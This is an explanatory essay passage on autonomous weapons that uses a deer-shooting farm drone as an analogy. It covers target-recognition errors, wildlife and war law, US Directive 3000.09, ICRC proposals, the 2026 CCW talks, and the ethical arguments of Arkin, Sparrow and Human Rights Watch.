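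Some targets are much harder to fake. Zak Kallenborn, a security analyst, told Scientific American that weapons that look for powerful radar signals work fairly well because a child walking down the street doesn't emit them. He considers weapons that rely only on a camera much more prone to error. The difference matters most where soldiers and civilians use the same roads. In 2007 the British military hastily redesigned its Brimstone missile for Afghanistan, fearing that it might mistake a bus full of schoolchildren for a lorry full of insurgents. The reason was the different traffic there, not a new measurement of the missile's accuracy.

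Surrendering is also harder when soldiers face only machines. CSIS quotes a captured Russian soldier who had seen nothing but drones and met his first Ukrainian soldier when he surrendered. The operator of a remotely piloted drone can see raised hands on the video and hold back. Later V2Us had no outside communication, so a soldier who raised his hands to one would have depended on its software to recognise the gesture. Nothing published about the V2U indicates that anyone has tested whether it can.

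### Who counts the wrong hits?

Outsiders know a good deal about the Patriot shootings because the victims were allies and the evidence survived. The British board had the Tornado's wreckage and data recorder, along with witness statements from Britain and the United States. Both governments had reasons to find the cause, though Central Command took more than 20 months to publish a summary of its F/A-18 investigation.

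A one-way attack drone usually destroys its own records when it explodes. If it had no radio link, its operators may not know what it hit. If it hit civilians, the survivors may not know that software chose where it struck, and the army that launched it has little reason to publish the mistake. Scientific American reported in 2024 that militaries don't release data on how well AI weapons perform in battle. None of the later accounts of the V2U or the Ukrainian drones gives an error rate.

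The photographs from the Felixer, the Australian device that poisons feral cats, are a better record than any of this. A comparable record for a drone in war would need to show what the drone's sensors detected, how it labelled each object and why it attacked or held back. The drone would have to send this record to someone before it exploded, and people other than its makers would have to check it. Secrecy and jamming make this hard during a war, but armies could collect much of the same evidence in trials with mixed traffic and no live explosives.

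### Jamming, speed and tired soldiers

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to make drones more autonomous. According to CSIS, drones that fly the last stretch autonomously hit their targets around 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for manually controlled drones. These estimates come from people who use or make the drones, not from a controlled trial. CSIS calls the improvement three- to fourfold, although the midpoints of the two ranges differ by a factor of five. A large gain is still plausible, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot just before impact often misses.

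But this evidence is about how well drones steer to a target, not how well they select one. Suppose people choose the wrong target five times in 100. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, 100 launches produce 15 hits, on average fewer than one of them on a wrong target. At 75 per cent, they produce 75 hits, nearly four of them on wrong targets. The share of wrong hits is 5 per cent in both cases, because better steering doesn't correct a mistaken choice.

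Jamming is a reason to let a drone choose its own target only when a person can't choose one before the link fails, for example when the drone has to search far behind the front. The army can then reach targets it otherwise couldn't, but it gives up the chance to check them. Russia's reported move to drones without radios fits this reasoning. The deer farmer has no such need because he doesn't face jamming, and if the link fails for some other reason, his drone can stop firing and fly home.

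Speed matters most in defence, where a missile or attack drone may leave too little time for a person to examine every object. Automatic systems already defend ships against fast incoming threats. In May 2026 Military Times described a US programme for software that detects small drones and distinguishes them from birds faster than a human operator can. The software is meant to detect drones more than 600 metres away and to work against those flying at 30 metres a second. A drone first seen at 600 metres and flying straight in at that speed would be 100 metres away after about 17 seconds. The programme still requires a person in the loop, so even when time is short, an army can use software to find targets without letting it decide to fire.

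The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired within about a minute because they expected a missile. Waiting would probably have saved two lives, but it would have been a mistake if the missile had been real. Whether firing faster saves lives therefore depends heavily on how often the threat is real, and in Iraq friendly aircraft were thousands of times more common than enemy missiles.

The third argument is that software could make fewer mistakes than frightened or exhausted soldiers. CSIS lists fatigue, stress and uneven skill as reasons to give software the job of recognising targets. The Australian trainee officers misjudged unarmed strangers even while sitting safely at a computer. Software doesn't get tired, and it can apply the same threshold to every lorry it sees in a day.

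That consistency is an advantage only if the threshold and the detector are good, because the drones also share any mistake. Software has outperformed experts in annual image-recognition tests for almost a decade, according to Scientific American, but those tests don't include an enemy who paints vehicles to fool the software. A fair comparison would give soldiers and software the same scenes, including decoys, civilians and people trying to surrender, and count how often each chose a wrong target. In 2023 the deputy commander of the UK's Strategic Command told a parliamentary inquiry that the British military was comparing autonomous and non-autonomous systems, but he didn't give any results.

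## What ethics and law require before such a drone is used

A farmer whose drone never mistook anything for a deer could still commit a crime by using it, because wildlife law often forbids chasing deer with drones. The laws of war permit killing, but whether an attack is lawful also depends on the target's legal status, the likely harm to bystanders and the care the attacker took, none of which can be determined from a detector's error rate alone.

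### Chasing and shooting deer from the air

In the United States, the main obstacle is the Airborne Hunting Act of 1971. Anyone who shoots at an animal while airborne in an aircraft, or who uses an aircraft to harass one, faces a fine of up to $5,000 and up to a year in prison. The Act counts any contrivance used for flight as an aircraft, which is broad enough to include a drone, and federal regulations list chasing, driving and herding as harassment.

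A drone that only chases deer therefore violates the Act's ban on harassment, although it is gentler than an armed drone in most other respects. The ban on shooting applies less clearly to a drone, because the farmer using it is on the ground. But a drone that flies close enough to shoot a deer will often disturb it first, and that would probably count as harassment.

The Act exempts people whom a state or the federal government employs or permits to protect land, wildlife, livestock or crops, among other things. Every three months, permit holders must report how many animals they took and what kind. With a permit, the Minnesota vegetable farm for which Temesgen and colleagues designed their drone could chase deer without breaking the Act. It would still have to follow state game rules and federal rules on flying drones.

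Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 also forbids anyone to operate a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without authorisation from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. A drone that only chases deer may be lawful in the United States, but only with a wildlife permit. A drone that shoots deer would also need FAA authorisation and a way to comply with state hunting law.

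England and Wales are stricter in some ways. The Deer Act 1991 makes it an offence to shoot at deer from a moving motor vehicle or to use one to drive deer, and its definition of a vehicle includes aircraft. Both are allowed on enclosed land where deer are usually kept, such as a deer park, if the occupier authorises it. A bean field that wild deer visit doesn't qualify, so both kinds of drone appear to be unlawful there. The Act also bans killing deer without a licence from an hour after sunset to an hour before sunrise, when a thermal camera is most useful.

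These bans apply to a farmer without a permit no matter how accurate the drone is. Reliability could matter when officials decide whether to grant a permit, since they could ask for weeks of unarmed flights over the same field or limit the permit to one strip of it.

### The deer that runs off wounded

A drone can shoot at the right species and still cause a great deal of suffering. A bullet generally has to hit the heart and lungs to kill a deer quickly, and the box a detector draws around the whole animal doesn't show where those are.

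Suppose a deer's vital area is a circle of radius r = 10 cm, the drone aims at its centre, and the shots scatter equally in every direction with a standard deviation of σ. The share of shots that land outside the circle is exp(−r² ÷ 2σ²). If σ is 3 cm, about one shot in 260 lands outside. At 5 cm it is one in seven, and at 10 cm it is six in ten. Many of these shots would still hit the deer, in the gut or a leg. A better detector would not reduce their number, because the drone identified the animal correctly every time.

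A hunter who wounds a deer is expected to follow it and kill it. A drone could track the deer by its heat, but someone would still have to kill it, perhaps in a wood where the drone had no safe shot. A farmer who sends the drone out and goes to bed may not learn that it wounded a deer.

A clean shot at a hind can leave her dependent calf to starve. Partly for this reason, the Deer Act protects the females of most species from April to October. A drone limited only to "deer" could shoot a nursing hind in June and still be within its limits, so its orders would also have to specify sex and season. Welfare depends on how many animals suffer and for how long, so testers would have to record where each shot landed, how quickly the deer died and how many escaped wounded.

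### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but states disagree about whether to add special rules. Three principles matter most.

Distinction means attackers may target only combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to protect civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing means and timing that put fewer of them at risk, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

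Distinction resembles the problem of the deer field, but proportionality has no good equivalent there. Suppose a detector correctly identifies a tank. Attacking it may be lawful if it is in open country, but may be a war crime if it has broken down beside a full hospital and the battle has moved 40 km away. The detector's output is the same in both cases, but the value of destroying the tank and the number of people nearby are different. That value depends on plans and events that the drone's camera doesn't record.

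A programmer could set a limit, such as no attack within 200 metres of a building. That would prevent some unlawful strikes, but the law sets no fixed ratio of civilian deaths to tanks destroyed that counts as "excessive". If the drone can't make that judgement, a commander has to make it before launch for every situation the drone might meet. This becomes harder the longer the drone flies and the larger the area it covers.

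In his working paper on target selection, Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into four parts. The attacker must gather information, assess its reliability, determine the target's legal status, and confirm that the information is about this particular person or object. A detector mainly helps with gathering information, and a calibrated score helps with judging reliability. Sari also argues that the duty applies to the specific person or object selected, so an attacker can't meet it by verifying that tanks in general are lawful targets.

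### Why a camera can't see a combatant

"Combatant" is a legal status that comes mainly from belonging to the armed forces of one side. Members usually wear uniforms, so a camera can often capture some evidence of membership. But an army's medics and chaplains wear uniforms too, and the law forbids attacking them. The armband that identifies a medic is small, and it may be muddy or on the arm facing away from the drone.

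Some civilians look like soldiers. A deer hunter, like an infantryman, may walk through a wood in camouflage with a rifle. If their clothes and weapons are alike, a clearer picture would not show which he is, because the difference lies in his relation to an army. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt, which for a drone amounts to a legal duty not to attack.

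A correct classification can go out of date, for example when a soldier surrenders or collapses from a wound. Colijn and Podar add that the legal definitions themselves can change, and a detector trained on the old ones would keep applying them. This second problem doesn't arise for a deer drone, because a change in the law doesn't change which animals are deer.

### What the American directive requires

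The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. Lundgren and Wood still used this definition in their November 2026 draft.

The directive doesn't ban these weapons. Its central rule, quoted in the online encyclopedia Surf Wiki, is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them, although the directive exempts some types, such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack.

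The directive also requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator before it continues. A careful farmer would want much the same from his drone. However, the directive sets no maximum error rate, so the officials who review each weapon must judge what is "appropriate".

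The directive treats a weapon as only semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A farmer who marks six deer on a screen and tells the drone to go after them would be using it as a semi-autonomous weapon. If he tells it to go after any deer in the field, the drone selects the targets.

### The Red Cross's two limits

The ICRC wants stricter rules for weapons aimed at people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a complete ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The ban would apply however accurate the weapon was.

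The ICRC's main reason is that it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon wouldn't create a serious risk of unlawful killings. The victims could be civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. A weapon that kills everyone who fits its profile could in effect deny quarter, or leave no survivors, and ordering that is a war crime.

The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to the police and to criminals. Outside war, human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A drone that targeted "intruders" could hardly meet that test, because it would use force based on that classification alone. The same problem would arise if the farmer retrained his deer drone to chase trespassers.

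The only objects the ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack are those that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. It would ban autonomous weapons from attacking objects that count as military only because of how someone is using them. Earlier drafts of the United Nations text included this limit, but the draft of July 2026 left it out.

### What states agreed in September 2026

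States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The talks require consensus, so any state can block a proposal. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a report, which Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes as a non-binding text that could lead to treaty negotiations.

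The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text a week later. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the text characterises lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that the laws of war apply to them, and requires human judgement and control. It also covers responsibility, accountability, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. His summary mentions no ban on weapons aimed at people.

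The characterisation covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target in a way that results in loss of life, without a human operator intervening. In another session that the United Nations transcribed, the chair explained that this depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a given class is covered. He distinguished this from a specific group, such as a formation that the attack's planners have identified themselves. For deer, the distinction is between "any deer" and "those six deer", much as it is in the American directive.

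The agreed wording disregards a weapon's purpose, so an army that took a deer-shooting drone to war would be using something close to a lethal autonomous weapon, because the drone's bullets can kill people. The ICRC's proposed ban would treat the same drone differently because the drone's target profile represents deer. Lundgren and Wood consider the agreed wording far too broad. They give the example of a system designed to destroy only equipment, which can still cause deaths when debris falls on a town.

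States weakened the text before adopting it. The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that the chair removed a paragraph on manufacture and other matters. Some delegations had objected to the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair thought "should" might dilute existing duties. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

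States also disagree about what the agreed references to human control mean. Turkey told the meeting that they create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct control of a weapon. Russia thinks each state should decide for itself what form control takes. Under a rule requiring human control, one army could therefore have a person approve every target, while another could have a person set a search area.

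### What the November conference decided

The full membership met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had urged members to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol. The talks ended with a weaker outcome than that.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument. They will also recommend its legal form, so a binding protocol is still possible but not promised. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, while nearly 100 countries wanted them.

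The ICRC regretted the decision and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a United Nations resolution the month before. So for now, an autonomous weapon aimed at soldiers isn't banned as such. Its user has to comply with the general laws of war, and states interpret for themselves how much human control those laws require.

### Should the more accurate killer be preferred?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the best-known case for autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He starts with the record of human soldiers, citing a US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Fear, anger and the desire for revenge all contribute to unlawful killings, and a machine has none of them.

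A machine also doesn't need to protect itself, so at a checkpoint it can risk being destroyed while it waits to see whether a car will stop, where a soldier would be risking death. Arkin doesn't expect machines to be perfect, but he argues that using them would save civilian lives if they break the laws of war less often than soldiers do.

Some governments take a similar view. According to Cherry (2021), the United States holds that autonomy could help weapons misidentify fewer targets and help predict harm to bystanders. Russia told the CCW meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

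If the factual premise is true, this is a serious argument, because anyone who insists on using a soldier must accept the extra deaths. But nobody has published the comparison needed to test that premise. The Australian trainee officers made many mistakes when deciding whether to shoot, but no one has tested an autonomous weapon on the same scenes. Arkin himself has supported a moratorium until such weapons can meet the standard.

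A lower error rate can also come with more deaths. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks and ten hit the wrong target. If machines are wrong half as often, but are so cheap and safe for their owners that the army carries out 300 attacks, 15 will hit the wrong target. It may also be wrong to compare the machine with a soldier working alone, because an army with a good detector can give it to the soldier as a second opinion, and the two together may do better than either alone.

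Arkin's robot would have a separate program, which he calls an ethical governor, that checks every proposed attack against the rules before allowing it. This is a more elaborate version of the deer drone's firing lock, and it also depends on correct labels.

### Who answers for a wrong strike?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects for a different reason in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and he considers who that could be when a machine chooses the target. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, and they may have been unable to predict its choices. Blaming the commander would be unfair because he didn't choose the target either. The machine can't be meaningfully punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that if nobody can justly be held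 responsible, it is wrong to use the weapon.

The argument is strongest against a machine whose choices nobody can predict. A detector with a fixed rule is easier to predict. If a commander knows that one target in 50 will be wrong and launches the drone over a busy road, he has risked other people's lives and can be held responsible, just as a person who lets a dangerous dog loose is responsible for the bite even though he didn't choose the victim.

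A careful commander is a harder case. Suppose he has good test results, picks an area thought to be empty and launches the drone for a sound reason, but it kills a shepherd. He may have done nothing blameworthy, and he didn't intend the death, so a war crimes conviction is unlikely. But the same can happen when people do the shooting. The soldiers who shot down the British Tornado had followed their rules. If a death for which nobody was to blame made a weapon unjust, many ordinary weapons would be unjust too.

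Sparrow's worry does reflect a real danger, because an army could divide the decisions among so many people that nobody ever has to answer for a death. Governments can reduce that danger by naming, before launch, the person responsible for the area, the target class and the evidence of reliability. They can also compensate victims without requiring proof of fault. Compensation doesn't satisfy people who think someone must be blamed for a killing, but it gives the army a reason to count its mistakes.

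### Is it wrong to sort people into targets?

The third argument would hold even if the machine never made a mistake and someone always took the blame. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise their targets because algorithms reduce people to data points. A machine can't understand the value of a life, so when it kills, no one has recognised the victim as a human being.

One reply to the dignity argument is that soldiers already often kill without considering the person they are killing. An artillery crew fires at map coordinates without seeing who is there, and a frightened conscript may shoot at a uniform without thinking about the man inside it. It's not obvious that either treats the victim with more respect than a machine would. A defender of the argument can answer that the conscript can at least see a man and decide to let him go. When a machine attacks anything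 that matches a profile, nobody can show mercy unless its designers have written an exception that happens to fit.

Tanks are also a problem for the argument. A weapon whose target profile describes a tank also kills the crew. The ICRC can explain why it would permit such a weapon, since a tank is much less likely than a person to be protected from attack. But if the wrong lies in killing people by algorithm, the crew seem to be wronged in the same way as the infantryman.

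Colijn and Podar argue that governments should regulate the classification algorithm itself rather than the results of these weapons, because the weapons' claimed benefits depend on turning potential targets into objects in categories. They mostly worry that classifiers are opaque and unreliable. Better testing could in principle address that worry, but not an objection to having a category called "people to kill". Human Rights Watch adds that bias in the training data could make a weapon discriminate between groups of people. This is partly a question of accuracy, so testers could look for it by counting errors for each group separately.

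### Which arguments apply to deer?

Arkin's argument applies to deer almost unchanged. If a drone wounded fewer animals than hunters do and put fewer people at risk, that would be a good reason to prefer it. The comparison is easier to make than in war, because a fair trial doesn't require a battlefield. The drone also doesn't need to hurry, because it isn't under fire.

Sparrow's argument about responsibility hardly applies to a deer that the drone was meant to shoot, because the farmer sent the drone to kill it and is clearly responsible. The argument becomes relevant if the drone shoots a neighbour's dog or a walker. Civil courts can already make the owner or the manufacturer pay for accidents, and the farmer who chose to launch the drone would be an obvious person to sue. Whether he also deserves punishment depends on what he knew about the drone's errors.

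Sorting animals by species doesn't seem to wrong them in the way that sorting people might. Wildlife law requires hunters to do it, and a deer isn't humiliated by being classified. Someone who believes it is wrong to kill deer to protect beans will object to the drone, but would object as much to a farmer with a rifle.

A deer drone also needs to detect people so that it can hold fire. This still sorts people, but into a category that protects them. The dignity argument applies to profiles that trigger force, so it gives no reason to leave out the check for people. If the drone shot a walker by mistake, the walker's complaint would be about negligence.

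### Three standards of trust

People who ask whether such a drone can be trusted may apply different standards. They may expect it to do better than the human it replaces, to keep its error rate below a fixed limit, or never to use force without a human decision.

| Standard | Evidence for a deer-shooting drone | Evidence for a weapon aimed at soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the human | The same fields and staged scenes for drones and hunters, counting wrong targets, wounded deer and danger to people | The same scenes for weapons and soldiers, with civilians, medics, decoys and people surrendering |
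| Below a fixed error rate | Enough independent encounters with people, livestock and pets, counted separately | The same for each protected group, repeated when the enemy or the software changes |
| Never without a human decision | Proof that the weapon can't fire without approval and that the supervisor rejects wrong targets | The same, plus proof that the supervisor can judge each target's legal status in time |

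Testers can feasibly compare a drone with human hunters when the scenes are difficult enough for both to make mistakes. Suppose hunters choose a wrong target in 4 per cent of staged encounters and a drone does so in 2 per cent. Testers would need about 1,100 encounters for the hunters and another 1,100 for the drone to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the error rates were one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, they would need about 470,000 for each.

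This standard can also be too easy to meet. In one version of the Australian test, the researchers' estimates imply that about two in three trainees would have shot a man holding a camera. A machine that shot half of such men would do better than the trainees, but it would still be unsafe.

A fixed limit avoids this, but someone has to choose the number, which should depend on how many people the drone will meet. Suppose it passes walkers on a public footpath 20,000 times a year, and the village will accept no more than one wrong shot in 1,000 years. The drone must then shoot by mistake in no more than one in 20 million encounters with people. By the rule of three, proving this directly would take 60 million encounters without a wrong shot. If the farmer closes the path during flights and only 20 encounters a year remain, 60,000 would be enough. Keeping people away can therefore do far more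 than further testing to help the drone meet the standard.

The law seldom provides such a number. The American directive has none, and the draft United Nations text that the ICRC praised in August required only that weapons be "adequately predictable and reliable". The 5 per cent limit that Moseby and colleagues set for the Felixer was reasonable for a poison that many local animals tolerate, but it would be far too high for a rifle fired near a footpath, where a mistake could kill someone.

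The arguments from responsibility and dignity both support requiring a human decision, whatever the weapon's error rate. A person must look at each target and answer for the choice. A test must show that the weapon won't fire without approval and that the person approving actually decides. Requiring a human decision doesn't guarantee few mistakes, since people ordered the missiles that brought down an American F/A-18 in 2003.

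Its supporters must also specify what the person decides. A farmer might approve each deer, a marked group of six, or any deer that enters the field before dawn. Only the first two are decisions about particular animals, and the drone must still keep track of those animals.

Applying the third standard to every target would sometimes lead to deaths, for example on a ship whose crew had no time to approve the interception of each incoming missile. The ICRC's proposal largely avoids this problem by banning autonomous attacks on people while allowing them on missiles, under strict limits. The farmer faces no such emergency and has time to consider each deer.
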